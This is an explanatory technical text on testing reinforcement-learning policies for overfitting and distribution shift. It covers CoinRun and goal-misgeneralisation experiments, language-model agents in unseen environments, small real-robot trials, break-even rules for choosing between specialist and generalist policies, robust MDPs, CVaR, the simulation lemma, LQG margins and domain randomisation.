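| Training mazes | Return in training, both networks | New mazes, convolutional network | New mazes, fully connected network |
|---|---|---|---|
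| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

All eight groups of agents looked perfect in training, but their returns on new mazes ranged from −0.6 to 2.1. The type of network also made a difference that did not show in training. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, which suits mazes where an object's value does not depend on its location.

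Cobbe and colleagues measured how the gap between training and test performance shrinks with more training levels. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin at the right without hitting an obstacle. All agents trained for 256 million steps, or roughly two million episodes, so an agent with 100 levels played each one about 20,000 times. The table shows the percentage of levels solved in training and on new levels, averaged over five runs, for a three-layer network and a deeper one called IMPALA-CNN.

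| Training levels | Three-layer: training / new | Gap | IMPALA-CNN: training / new | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 / 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 / 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 / 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 / 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 / 72.5 | 23.2 | 97.7 / 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 / 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 / 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 / 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 / 98.3 | −0.2 |

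For both networks, the agents with the best training scores did worst on new levels, so choosing by training score alone would have selected the worst agents for those levels.

There is no standard number of training levels that prevents overfitting. In a maze task from the same study, the gap between training and test performance was still 11.7 points with 16,000 training mazes and disappeared only at around 128,000.

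Even with no gap between its training and test scores, an agent can still have a lot left to learn. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins per level, agents trained on 25,600 levels scored 12.2 both in training and on new levels, while agents trained on unlimited levels scored 15.9 on new levels.

If the designer uses held-out levels to choose between policies, the chosen policy's score on those levels will also tend to be too high, as it does when the designer chooses by simulated scores. To estimate the chosen policy's performance fairly, the designer needs another set of levels that wasn't used to make the choice.

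### Language-model agents in unseen environments

For language-model agents, it matters whether the test holds out tasks or whole environments. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that much of the evidence that reinforcement learning generalises comes from new tasks similar to those in training. In such a test, an agent that learned to shop on one website might be given another shopping site. A harder test would give it different tools, states and goals.

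Xi, Guo and colleagues ran both kinds of test in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026). They trained the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the Qwen2.5 language model in one of five text environments at a time. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and SearchQA requires answering questions with a search engine. TextCraft involves crafting items as in the game Minecraft, AlfWorld consists of household tasks, and BabyAI is a grid world.

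Within one environment, the agents generalised well. The larger model solved 17.4% of the hard WebShop tasks before training and 77.5% after training only on the easy ones. The next table shows how much training changed the larger model's scores across environments.

| Trained in | Change there | Average change in the other four | Worst result among those four |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 | −2.4 (AlfWorld) |
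| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 | −9.8 (AlfWorld) |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 | +1.0 (SearchQA) |
| AlfWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 | −1.6 (SearchQA) |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 | −18.3 (WebShop) |

On average, training raised the larger model's score by about 41 points in the training environment and by 3.44 points in unseen ones. The smaller model gained an average of 3.32 points in unseen environments.

These differences are large, but most of them are not evidence of overfitting. An agent that gains 65 points in its training environment and 3 in others has learned something specific to that environment without getting worse at much else. The scores from before training show this, and comparing only the final training and test scores would have hidden it.

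The agent trained in BabyAI did get worse in WebShop, where its score fell from 28.59 to 10.25. Xi and colleagues explain that BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, so the agent came to depend on the list, which WebShop does not provide. Its average change of −3.2 hides this drop, because the same agent improved by 5.6 points in TextCraft. A designer who knows where the agent will work should look at the result for the most similar environment instead of the average.

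Liu and colleagues are more pessimistic. In their preliminary experiments, scores in unseen environments fell during training while scores in the training environment rose. They used a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, and gave it some preparatory training before their main experiments, including on environments later used for testing. Its scores in unseen environments may therefore have started higher and had more room to fall, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

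Their test procedure also guards against a lucky result. They save the model every 15 training steps, average the success rates of the last four saved versions, and repeat each experiment with three seeds. Xi and colleagues average eight attempts at each task, which reduces noise in testing but does not show how much the results would differ in a second training run.

### The coin that moved

Even a large set of held-out levels shares whatever the generator never varies. In CoinRun, the coin always lies at the right-hand end. An agent that has learned to fetch the coin and an agent that has learned to run right will therefore behave alike, and

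J_M(π_coin) = J_M(π_right) for every level M from the generator

No number of ordinary levels can tell these two policies apart.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues separated them by moving the coin. They trained an agent on 100,000 ordinary levels, far more than Cobbe and colleagues' agents needed to close most of the gap, then placed the coin at random reachable positions. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

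In goal misgeneralisation, the agent keeps its skills but pursues something other than the reward, whereas in a capability failure it dies or gets stuck. A test should count these outcomes separately, since a single success rate treats both simply as failures.

The success rate can also be misleadingly high. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The coin often lies on the way, so an agent can pick it up without aiming for it. The paper suggests that the 3.63-point difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

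Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by calculating how often a policy that cannot see the coin would touch it anyway. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than such a policy would, so the coin may have had some influence on its behavior.

Moving the coin doesn't show what the agent is aiming for. It might be heading for the wall at the end of the level, for instance. To check, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had mostly learned the colour and not the shape.

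A designer can test for overfitting by listing the features that always accompany the reward in training, such as a position or a colour, and making a few environments that separate those features from the reward. These tests can miss overfitting to features the designer hasn't noticed.

If this test shows that an agent has learned the wrong goal, a small change to the training levels may fix it. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved their agent's behaviour by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to handle coins anywhere. If the coin will always be at the right-hand end in deployment, an agent that has learned to run right does no harm.

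### Parameters beyond the training range

Many simulators let the designer change physical parameters directly, as Packer and colleagues did with the length of CartPole's pole. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes such changes from noise. Noise alters sensor readings, motor commands or their results differently at each step, while parameters such as a robot's mass or joint friction stay fixed within an environment and shift the results systematically. A policy trained in a noiseless simulator can fail when noise is added or when the parameters change, so both need testing.

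The quantity to measure is

J_test(π*), where π* maximises J_train(π)

and the parameters in the test follow a different distribution from those in training. Zhao and colleagues report that existing algorithms were generally vulnerable to such changes, and that choosing an algorithm by its training return led to the wrong choice for generalisation.

A designer can change one parameter in small steps until the policy fails, then compare the failure point with the limits expected at the deployment site. A policy that fails at 30% extra load is fine if the load will never vary by more than 10%. Some parameters also need to be tested together, such as heat, current and voltage stress in the tests of worn motors. The test can't cover anything the simulator leaves out, such as the soft-close damper on the office drawer.

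### How to read a results table

In *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on a computing service. The software Kubernetes can run several copies of a service and add or remove them as traffic changes. Running too many copies wastes money, while running too few causes slow responses or errors, which count as violations.

Their reference controller is a fixed rule that aims for 70% processor use:

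new number of copies = current number × (processor use in % / 70), rounded up

With four copies at 90%, the rule asks for six. The number always stays between one and ten.

The researchers trained five PPO agents on a "variable" workload, in which traffic wanders randomly between 30 and 250 requests per minute. They then ran the agents on that workload and five others without further training. All tests used a simulator calibrated with measurements from a small real cluster. The table shows average violations, with the standard deviation over the five agents.

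| Workload | PPO | Fixed rule | Extra cost of PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable (used in training) | 12.6 ± 12.8 | 10.8 | 13% |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 41% |
| Periodic | 0 | 0 | 36% |
| Ramp (steady increase) | 0 | 0 | 18% |
| Bursty (random spikes) | 13.7 ± 5.6 | 30.0 | 24% |
| Flash (one sudden threefold spike) | 19.1 ± 17.8 | 15.0 | 43% |

The rest of the table gives reason to doubt the researchers' conclusion that the agents handle three of the five new workloads and fail on bursty and flash traffic because they had not seen it before. The PPO column supports that conclusion only when read alone.

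The agents already had 12.6 violations on their training workload, and the increase was only 1.1 on bursty traffic and 6.5 on flash traffic. The fixed rule, which was not trained on any workload, also had violations on these three workloads and none on the others. These three are evidently harder, and PPO performed much better than the rule on bursty traffic.

A simple correction subtracts the rule's increase from the agent's:

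(PPO on new workload − PPO on training workload) − (rule on new workload − rule on training workload)

For bursty traffic, this gives 1.1 − 19.2 = −18.1, which is no sign of overfitting. For flash traffic, it gives 6.5 − 4.2 = 2.3 extra violations. With five agents and a standard deviation of 17.8, the flash average alone has a standard error of about 8, so the difference of 2.3 could easily be due to chance.

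The correction assumes that a harder workload affects both controllers equally, which may be wrong. The fixed rule only reacts after processor use has risen, so sudden spikes may be especially hard for it. A better comparison would be with PPO agents trained on bursty or flash traffic. If those agents did much better on that traffic than the agents trained on the variable workload, the difference would be H, the harm from training on the wrong workload. The study trained every agent on the variable workload, so H can't be calculated from its results.

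The same experiment shows why a small gap is a poor reason to choose a policy. SAC, another learning algorithm, went from 1.9 violations on the training workload to 8.1 on bursty traffic. That is a bigger increase than PPO's, but SAC still had fewer violations than PPO on both workloads. It also cost more, so the choice depends on how much a violation costs.

The paper defines violations as a count of steps in a 240-step test, yet some entries for other algorithms are far above 240. The unit must be something else, so it is safer to use the numbers to compare controllers than to read them as a share of running time.

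The layout is still a good template. It includes the training condition, a reference controller that needed no training, the spread across training runs, and the resources used to produce each result.

### A second simulator

Changing a simulator's parameters doesn't change its code, so a policy that exploits an error in how the code calculates contact may keep exploiting it at every mass and friction setting. Running the frozen policy in a different simulator can expose this. For example, the navigation agents that learned to slide along walls in Habitat would have got stuck in a simulator where robots stop when they hit a wall.

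The score may also drop because the second simulator is less accurate, because its version of the task is harder, or because someone made a mistake in the conversion, such as listing the robot's joints in a different order. It helps to run a simple hand-written controller in both simulators. If its score drops as much as the learned policy's, the new setup is probably the cause.

Good scores in both simulators are limited evidence against overfitting, because the simulators can make the same simplification, such as motors that respond instantly. A policy that depends on that simplification will score well in both.

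### A short trial on the real system

Only a trial on the real system includes the errors that nobody thought to simulate. Its main limitation is the small number of runs. Suppose a robot succeeds in 20 out of 20. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁰. The highest failure rate that still gives a perfect result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

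If a robot succeeds in all 20 runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is therefore almost 14%. With one failure, the limit rises to about 22%. The designer needs 59 runs without a failure to show, at the same confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. At five minutes per run, the 299 runs take about 25 hours.

Comparing two policies is just as hard. If one succeeds in 18 of 20 runs and the other in 14 of 20, the difference may be due to chance. Two equally good policies would produce a difference at least that large about 24% of the time, by Fisher's exact test.

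A trial of 20 runs on the robot can expose a large sim-to-real gap, even though it can't show that a policy is reliable. Suppose a policy succeeds in 95% of simulated runs but in only 14 of 20 runs on the robot. If its true success rate on the robot were 95%, a result that bad would occur in about one in 3,000 such trials.

These calculations also assume that each run is an independent sample from the deployment distribution. Twenty runs on one afternoon share the same light, floor and battery, so they are weak evidence of how the policy will perform on a wet morning. In a deterministic simulator, a policy that always takes its most probable action repeats the same episode every time it starts from the same state, so 20 runs from that state amount to a single test. A designer who can do only 20 real runs should spread them over different days, objects and starting positions, and record the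 conditions of each run to help trace the cause of any failure.

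## Choosing between peak performance and generalisation from the risk of shift

Tests can show how two policies score with and without a shift, but which one to deploy also depends on how often the shift will occur. The usual choice is between a specialist, trained only in the nominal environment (the designer's best model of the deployment site), and a generalist, trained across many variations of that environment. The specialist tends to do better when the model is accurate, and the generalist when it is inaccurate.

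### The break-even share

Let p be the share of deployment episodes that take place under shifted conditions. Let a be the specialist's lead in nominal conditions and b the generalist's lead under shift. The generalist gains b in a share p of the episodes and loses a in the rest, so its average advantage is

H = p·b − (1 − p)·a

This is the harm H from deploying the more tightly fitted policy, written in terms of p. It is positive when p exceeds the break-even share

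p* = a / (a + b)

In a hypothetical example, the specialist succeeds in 95% of nominal episodes and 40% of shifted ones, while the generalist succeeds in 88% and 80%. The specialist's advantage in nominal episodes, a, is then 7 points, and the generalist's advantage in shifted episodes, b, is 40 points. The break-even share of shifted episodes, p*, is 7/47, so the specialist is the better choice if fewer than about 15% of episodes will be shifted.

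The wrong policy scores (a + b)·|p − p*| points lower on average than the right one. Picking the generalist when the true share is 14% loses only 0.4 points, while picking the specialist when it is 50% loses 16.5. An error in estimating p therefore matters little when the true share is near the threshold.

This calculation treats all failures as equally bad, but often they are not. A robot that fumbles a part in its usual position may waste only the part, while one that slips on unfamiliar ground may break a leg. If losing a success under shift is k times as bad as losing one in nominal conditions, the threshold becomes a/(a + kb). With k = 10, it falls to 7/407, or about 1.7%.

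The generalist may also cost more to train. If the extra cost is worth c points of success rate, the threshold rises to (a + c)/(a + b), which is 19% in the original example with c = 2.

Cobbe and colleagues' CoinRun scores allow a rough calculation for a game that ships with 100 fixed levels and occasionally serves a new one. Agents trained on the 100 levels are the specialists, and agents trained on unlimited levels are the generalists. If the generalists do about as well on the 100 levels as on any others, then with the three-layer network the specialist's advantage on the fixed levels, a, is 9.5 points and the generalist's advantage on new levels, b, is 23.2. The specialist is therefore better until new levels make up 29% of play. With the deeper network, a is only 1.1 and b is 31.7, so the threshold drops to about 3%. There is little reason to specialise with the deeper network, because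 the generalist does almost as well on the fixed levels.

The threshold p* is only as accurate as the estimates of a and b. If the 95% and 88% in the invented example came from 100 runs each, the 7-point lead would be uncertain by almost 8 points either way, and p* could be anywhere from zero to about 27%. The designer can usually get a precise enough estimate of a by running thousands more nominal episodes in the simulator. Estimating b is harder because it depends on which shifts occur. Some may be unlike anything in the generalist's training, so that both policies fail. If both do equally badly in half of all shifted episodes for this reason, b averages 20 points and p* rises to 26%.

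### Estimating how often conditions will shift

The designer only needs enough evidence to tell whether p is above or below p*. Many sites already keep records, such as the loads a machine has carried or the traffic a server has handled. If tests have shown the load at which the specialist starts to fail, the designer can count how many past episodes exceeded it.

A log with no shifted episodes also puts an upper limit on p. By the same calculation as for a robot trial without failures, 19 independent episodes without a shift are enough to bring the 95% upper confidence limit below the 15% threshold, but 173 are needed to bring it below the 1.7% threshold that applies when failures under shift are ten times as serious.

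Logs contain only what someone measured before deployment, so they cannot show how customers or opponents will respond to the new policy.

Where records are missing, the designer can collect new ones in a pilot at the site. The pilot can use an existing controller or a human operator instead of either candidate policy, as long as the sensors record the conditions and the conditions do not depend on who or what is in control.

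Wang and colleagues note that their bound on the error of an average also holds for test episodes drawn from a fixed distribution, so it can be used to plan the size of a pilot. The bound requires 185 episodes to estimate p to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, and 738 to estimate it to within 5. These numbers cover the worst case, and fewer episodes are enough when p is small. The bound does not cover changes in conditions after the pilot.

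If neither logs nor a pilot is available, people who know the site may be able to estimate a range for how often shift will occur. Suppose they expect it in 2% to 10% of episodes. That whole range is below 15%, so the specialist is the better choice if all failures are equally bad. It is also above 1.7%, so the generalist is better if failures under shift are ten times as bad as other failures. Experts can be too confident, so it helps to check whether a somewhat wider range would change the decision.

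### What a pilot is worth

Suppose the designer of the invented example thinks there is a 70% chance that p is 0.05 and a 30% chance that it is 0.5. The weighted average of p is 0.185, which is above the threshold.

| | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 92.25 | 67.5 | 84.8 |
| Generalist | 87.6 | 84.0 | 86.5 |
| Better policy in each case | 92.25 | 84.0 | 89.8 |

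Without more information, the designer should choose the generalist, which succeeds 86.5% of the time on average, against 84.8% for the specialist. A designer who knew p beforehand could choose the better policy in each case and average 89.8%. Knowing p would therefore raise the average success rate by about 3.3 percentage points, which is the most that a pilot measuring only p could add.

Even a small pilot provides most of this value, because the two possible shares are far apart. If the designer observes ten episodes and deploys the specialist when at most two are shifted, the expected success rate rises by 2.9 points. With three episodes, deploying the specialist only when none is shifted raises it by 2.2 points. Observing a single episode raises it by 0.6 points.

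Whether to run the pilot depends on how long the policy will be in use. A gain of 2.9 points amounts to about 290 extra successes over 10,000 episodes, which may easily justify ten observations, but only about three over 100 episodes. The pilot has no value for this choice if its result could not change the decision. For example, if p could only be 0.2 or 0.5, the generalist would be better either way.

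### Expected return, worst case and worst fraction

The break-even rule maximises expected return, so it requires at least a rough estimate of p. A designer who lacks this estimate, or who must avoid certain failures, may prefer a criterion that gives more weight to bad conditions.

The most cautious option is to judge each policy by its worst case. The designer specifies a set 𝒫 of transition probabilities that seem possible, finds each policy's lowest expected return over that set, and picks the policy for which this is highest:

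max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of J_P(π) ]

A problem of this form is a robust Markov decision process. *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) starts from the observation that optimal policies can be very sensitive to transition probabilities, which people often estimate inaccurately. Garud Iyengar published a closely related approach the same year.

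The set can come from data. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes estimating each probability from past transitions and allowing every value within some margin of the estimate, which can be wider for transitions with few observations. An earlier paper with the same title (2010) uses the observed history to build a region that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the region does contain them, the policy's real expected return is at least its worst-case score.

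Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes, lies between these two criteria. Here, each outcome is the policy's success rate in one of the conditions it may meet. Applying CVaR to single episodes would not help, because each episode either succeeds or fails, so the policy that fails less often is never worse for any α.

In the invented example both policies do worse under shift, so the worst conditions are the shifted ones. If p is smaller than α, shifted conditions make up a share p/α of the worst fraction. CVaR is then just the ordinary average with p/α in place of p, and the generalist wins when

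p > α·p*

With α = 0.2, the threshold falls from 15% to 3%. With α = 0.1, it falls to 1.5%, close to the 1.7% that results from counting each failure under shift ten times.

This agrees with the general formula that Grand-Clément gives, in which Q is a reweighted version of the original probabilities P:

CVaR_α(X) = min over Q of E_Q[X], where Q(ω) ≤ P(ω)/α for every outcome ω

CVaR is thus the worst expected return over all distributions in which no outcome is more than 1/α times as likely as the designer thinks. At α = 1 it equals the expected return under the designer's distribution, and as α approaches zero it approaches the worst return that has nonzero probability.

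The table applies the three criteria to the invented example, with the specialist's score first and the generalist's second.

| Share of shifted episodes | Expected return | CVaR, worst fifth | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 93.9 / 87.8 | 89.5 / 87.2 | 40 / 80 |
| 5% | 92.3 / 87.6 | 81.3 / 86.0 | 40 / 80 |
| 20% | 84.0 / 86.4 | 40 / 80 | 40 / 80 |

At 2% only the worst case favours the generalist. At 5% CVaR does too, and at 20% all three criteria agree.

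### The case for and against each criterion

Expected return is the natural choice when a policy will run many times with similar stakes, because the total return is then likely to be close to the expected return times the number of episodes. It also uses everything the designer knows about how often different conditions occur.

Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, argue that optimising the average can be unacceptable where safety or regulation requires good performance in conditions that contribute little to the average, and where there is not enough validation. A defender of expected return can answer that the losses should reflect how bad those failures are, as with the factor of ten. This is right in principle, but it lowers the threshold so far that the designer needs a reliable estimate of a very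 small p. If the failure is a serious injury, the designer cannot estimate its frequency by running the policy until enough injuries have occurred.

Comparing agents by their worst case avoids this problem because it ignores how often each case occurs. Critics call it too cautious for the same reason. In the invented example, the generalist comes out ahead by this criterion even if a shift happens only once in a million episodes and the generalist scores 7 points lower in each of the others.

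The result of worst-case training also depends heavily on which conditions the designer includes in the set. Lanier and colleagues explain that a set that is too narrow leaves the agent vulnerable to ordinary conditions the designer left out, while one that is too broad makes the agent overly cautious. In their example, a robot has to find a bowl in one of three cabinets, one of which is locked, and incurs a penalty for a failed attempt. If the set includes the possibility that the bowl is in the locked cabinet, the robot can never be sure of success, and under the worst-case solution it does not always try. But in deployment the bowl will always be in a cabinet the robot can open, so it should always try.

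To address this, the researchers leave out any condition in which no policy could reach a chosen minimum return. This is reasonable if the designer is confident that the real task is achievable, but it does not help with conditions that are achievable but very rare.

Some of the caution arises because researchers often assume, for mathematical convenience, that the uncertainty set is rectangular. This means that the transition probabilities can take their worst values separately in each state, or for each state and action. For a robot on a floor of unknown friction, a rectangular set allows the floor to be slippery wherever the robot needs grip and sticky wherever it needs to slide. A real floor is more likely to have similar friction throughout, so the worst case in the set may be far worse than anything the robot will encounter.

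The assumption makes the problem much easier to solve. Grand-Clément shows that without it, even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. With the assumption, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, describe a robust algorithm with the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary algorithm.

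*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) shows that the benefit of a robust policy can depend heavily on the shape of the uncertainty set. In one experiment, a policy optimised for the nominal model had a worst-case return of 31.51 over a set that was rectangular by state. A robust policy raised this by about 7 points to 38.69, although the paper warns that it may sacrifice performance under other plausible dynamics. Over a set that links the states through shared factors, the nominal policy's worst-case return was already 35.63, and a robust policy raised it by less than 1 point to 36.56.

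Such linked sets, called r-rectangular, were meant to be less conservative. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) later reported, as a surprising finding, that one can solve these problems by extending the set to one that is rectangular by state and action. So the designer can't judge how conservative a set is from the label "rectangular" alone, and has to check which environments it contains.

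Considering only policies without memory can also make the worst case look worse than it needs to be. In Grand-Clément's example, one of two actions always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but nobody knows which is which. The best policy without memory picks at random every time, while a policy that remembers the first result can choose correctly from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, their worst-case returns are 2.4 and 4.3, respectively.

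Despite these problems, planning for the worst case suits decisions where a failure would be very harmful and its frequency is unknown, provided that the designer can put sensible limits on the set. It fits the verdict "different in known ways", because the known differences provide those limits. If the verdict is "unknown", the guarantee covers only the changes the designer thought of.

CVaR lets the designer choose a degree of caution, but α rarely has an obvious value, and the choice can decide the result, as at 5% in the table. CVaR also relies on the part of the distribution with the least data. If a pilot covers 200 conditions, the worst 5% are only ten conditions. Because the reweighting multiplies existing probabilities, a condition the designer assigned zero probability still has zero weight.

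CVaR is also harder to optimise over a whole episode, because its limit of 1/α applies to the entire sequence of states and so links all the steps. Applying CVaR separately at each step makes the usual step-by-step methods work again, but this version can be far more cautious, because with α = 0.1 a sequence can become 10 times as likely after one step and 100 times as likely after two. Grand-Clément also points out that the per-step version's score can depend on when the rewards arrive, even if the distribution of the total return is the same.

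### Why a small modelling error gives only a weak guarantee

All three criteria require some idea of how badly a policy will do under shift. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, provides a bound on this that a designer can calculate from the size of the model's error, without testing the policy.

Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, so that the discounted return is at most 1/(1 − γ). Suppose the model and the real environment have the same rewards, and that in every state their probabilities for the next state differ by at most ε in L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute differences. Then for any fixed policy π,

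|J_real(π) − J_model(π)| ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²)

To see why, let D be the largest possible difference in value between the two environments, over all starting states. An L1 error of ε means that a share ε/2 of the probability goes to the wrong next states. Each wrong state can cost at most the whole remaining return, 1/(1 − γ). After that step the two environments may continue to diverge, which adds at most γD. So

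D ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)) + γD

and solving for D gives the lemma. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) highlights the square in the result: the bound grows with the square of the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter.

At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 49.5 out of a maximum return of 100. A model that misplaces only half a percent of the probability at each step could therefore misestimate the return by about half of its maximum.

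Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain that the usual proof overstates the error. It treats the model as misplacing another ε/2 of the probability at every step, which eventually adds up to more than all the probability there is. By tracking how much the two distributions still overlap, they obtain

|J_real(π) − J_model(π)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

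The table compares the two bounds for ε = 0.01.

| γ | Maximum return | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 833 |

At γ = 0.999, the original lemma allows an error five times the maximum return, so it guarantees nothing. The improved bound is still very large, and it cannot be lowered because Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches it exactly. In their example, the agent in the model stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, but in the real environment it has a chance of ε/2 at each step of falling into an inescapable state with no reward.

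The bound is so large because it covers permanent failures of this kind. If the agent in the example recovered after five steps without reward, it would lose only about 2.4 points out of 100 at γ = 0.99 with the same ε of 0.01, not 33.1. The modelling error is the same size in both cases, but testing the policy would tell them apart.

The guarantee is weaker still for a policy that was optimised in the model. Lobel and Parr show that such a policy can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice the bound, or 66 points in this case. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from how people train simulators, not from tighter analysis. Its version of the lemma weights each error by how often the policy visits that state and action, so errors in places the policy never visits don't count. The lemma is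 too loose to replace measurement when a designer is choosing between two policies.

### Optimal controllers with almost no safety margin

The simulation lemma at least guarantees that the loss shrinks to zero as the modelling error does, but it assumes bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1. Control engineers often use unbounded cost functions, and with these even a tiny modelling error can be disastrous.

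Doyle proved this for a standard type of controller in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (1978). In linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, the system is linear, the noise is Gaussian, and the cost is quadratic in the system's deviations and the control effort. Engineers can calculate the optimal controller exactly. It uses a Kalman filter to estimate the system's state from noisy measurements and multiplies the estimate by fixed gains to set the control signal.

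A gain margin is the amount by which an actuator's real strength can differ from its modelled strength before the system becomes unstable. If the controller could observe the whole state directly, the optimal design would be guaranteed to work even with an actuator at half its modelled strength. Doyle showed that no margin is guaranteed when the controller has to rely on a Kalman filter to estimate the state.

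His counterexample has only two state variables. Let m be the actuator's real strength divided by its modelled strength, so that m = 1 if the model is right. The system can be stable only if

1 + (1 − m)·d·f > 0 and d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)·d·f > 0

with f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Here q is the weight on deviations relative to control effort, and σ is the strength of the random disturbances that the filter assumes. The first condition requires m to be less than 1 + 1/(df).

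When q and σ are both 1, the system becomes unstable if the actuator is about 6% stronger than in the model. When both are 9,600, d and f are 100, and the system becomes unstable if the actuator is just over 0.01% too strong or, by the second condition, 1% too weak. Both margins shrink towards zero as q and σ grow.

The controller in this example is exactly optimal for its model. It did not result from limited training data, and it does not exploit a simulator bug. Most calibrations would miss a small enough modelling error. In the break-even rule, b can be very large even when the shift is tiny, and a perfect nominal score does not reveal this.

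Doyle's result shows that an optimal controller can be this fragile, not that it usually is. The simple controller for CartPole, for example, tolerated large changes in the length and mass of the pole. Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margins of each design. He also suggested that they might improve a design by making the filter less optimal, for instance by adding fictitious noise when they calculate the filter.

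## Training on varied environments and what it costs

Doyle's idea of designing for more noise than the model contains has a counterpart in reinforcement learning. In domain randomisation, the designer varies the simulator during training so that the policy cannot rely on one exact mass, friction or delay. This is the usual way to train a generalist, and it needs no new learning algorithm:

1. The designer chooses which parameters to vary. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) lists physical properties such as mass, sensor noise, and features of the scene such as lighting and texture.
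2. The designer sets a range for each parameter, or a more detailed probability distribution.
3. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws new values.
4. The agent plays the episode, and an ordinary algorithm such as PPO updates the policy.
5. After training, the designer freezes the policy and tests it at the nominal values, across the range and beyond it.

Training then maximises the average return over the chosen distribution p:

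max over π of E_{ξ∼p}[ J_ξ(π) ]

where ξ is one draw of the parameters. According to *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), the original versions used broad uniform ranges that looked reasonable for each parameter.

Varying the training environment even slightly can improve a policy's returns when test conditions vary. *GzDRL* (2026) describes two policies trained to balance an inverted pendulum on a simulated quadrotor. One trained with fixed parameters, and the other with mass, inertia and motor response times that changed by up to 10% every ten episodes. Over 1,000 test episodes with random parameters, the policy trained on varied parameters had an average return of 643 (standard deviation 232), compared with 440 (standard deviation 176) for the fixed-parameter policy. During training, the fixed-parameter policy had the higher return, 428 compared with 398. This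 difference doesn't measure how much the variation reduces performance under the nominal parameters, because the two policies were training under different conditions.

### Why the nominal score can fall

One policy has to suit conflicting dynamics. Suppose a walking robot earns a reward equal to its speed v, but falls and earns nothing if v exceeds the floor's grip μ. The nominal floor has μ = 1, so the specialist walks at speed 1. Now suppose training draws μ uniformly between 1 − w and 1 + w, and the policy cannot sense the grip. For speeds within that range, the average reward is

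v · (1 + w − v) / 2w

With w = 0.2, the best speed is 0.8. The robot never falls, but it gives up a fifth of its reward on the nominal floor. With w = 0.5, the best speed is 0.75, and the robot falls on a quarter of the floors. Walking at 0.5 would prevent every fall but lower the average reward from 0.56 to 0.5. A wide range can therefore make a policy cautious on the nominal floor and still leave it failing on the hardest floors. A policy that could infer the grip from its first few steps would avoid much of this lost reward.

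Conflicting dynamics do not always lower the nominal score. In the catapult example, the best compromise between Mars and Venus was a setting of 0.5, which would have been ideal for a nominal planet exactly halfway between them.

Varied environments can also be harder to learn. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, trained agents to control Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. Domain randomisation varied the torso's mass from 0.5 to 1.5 times its default and friction from 0.1 to 0.9 times. Over the same range, the randomised agents had an average return of 3,864, while PPO agents trained without variation had 5,659.

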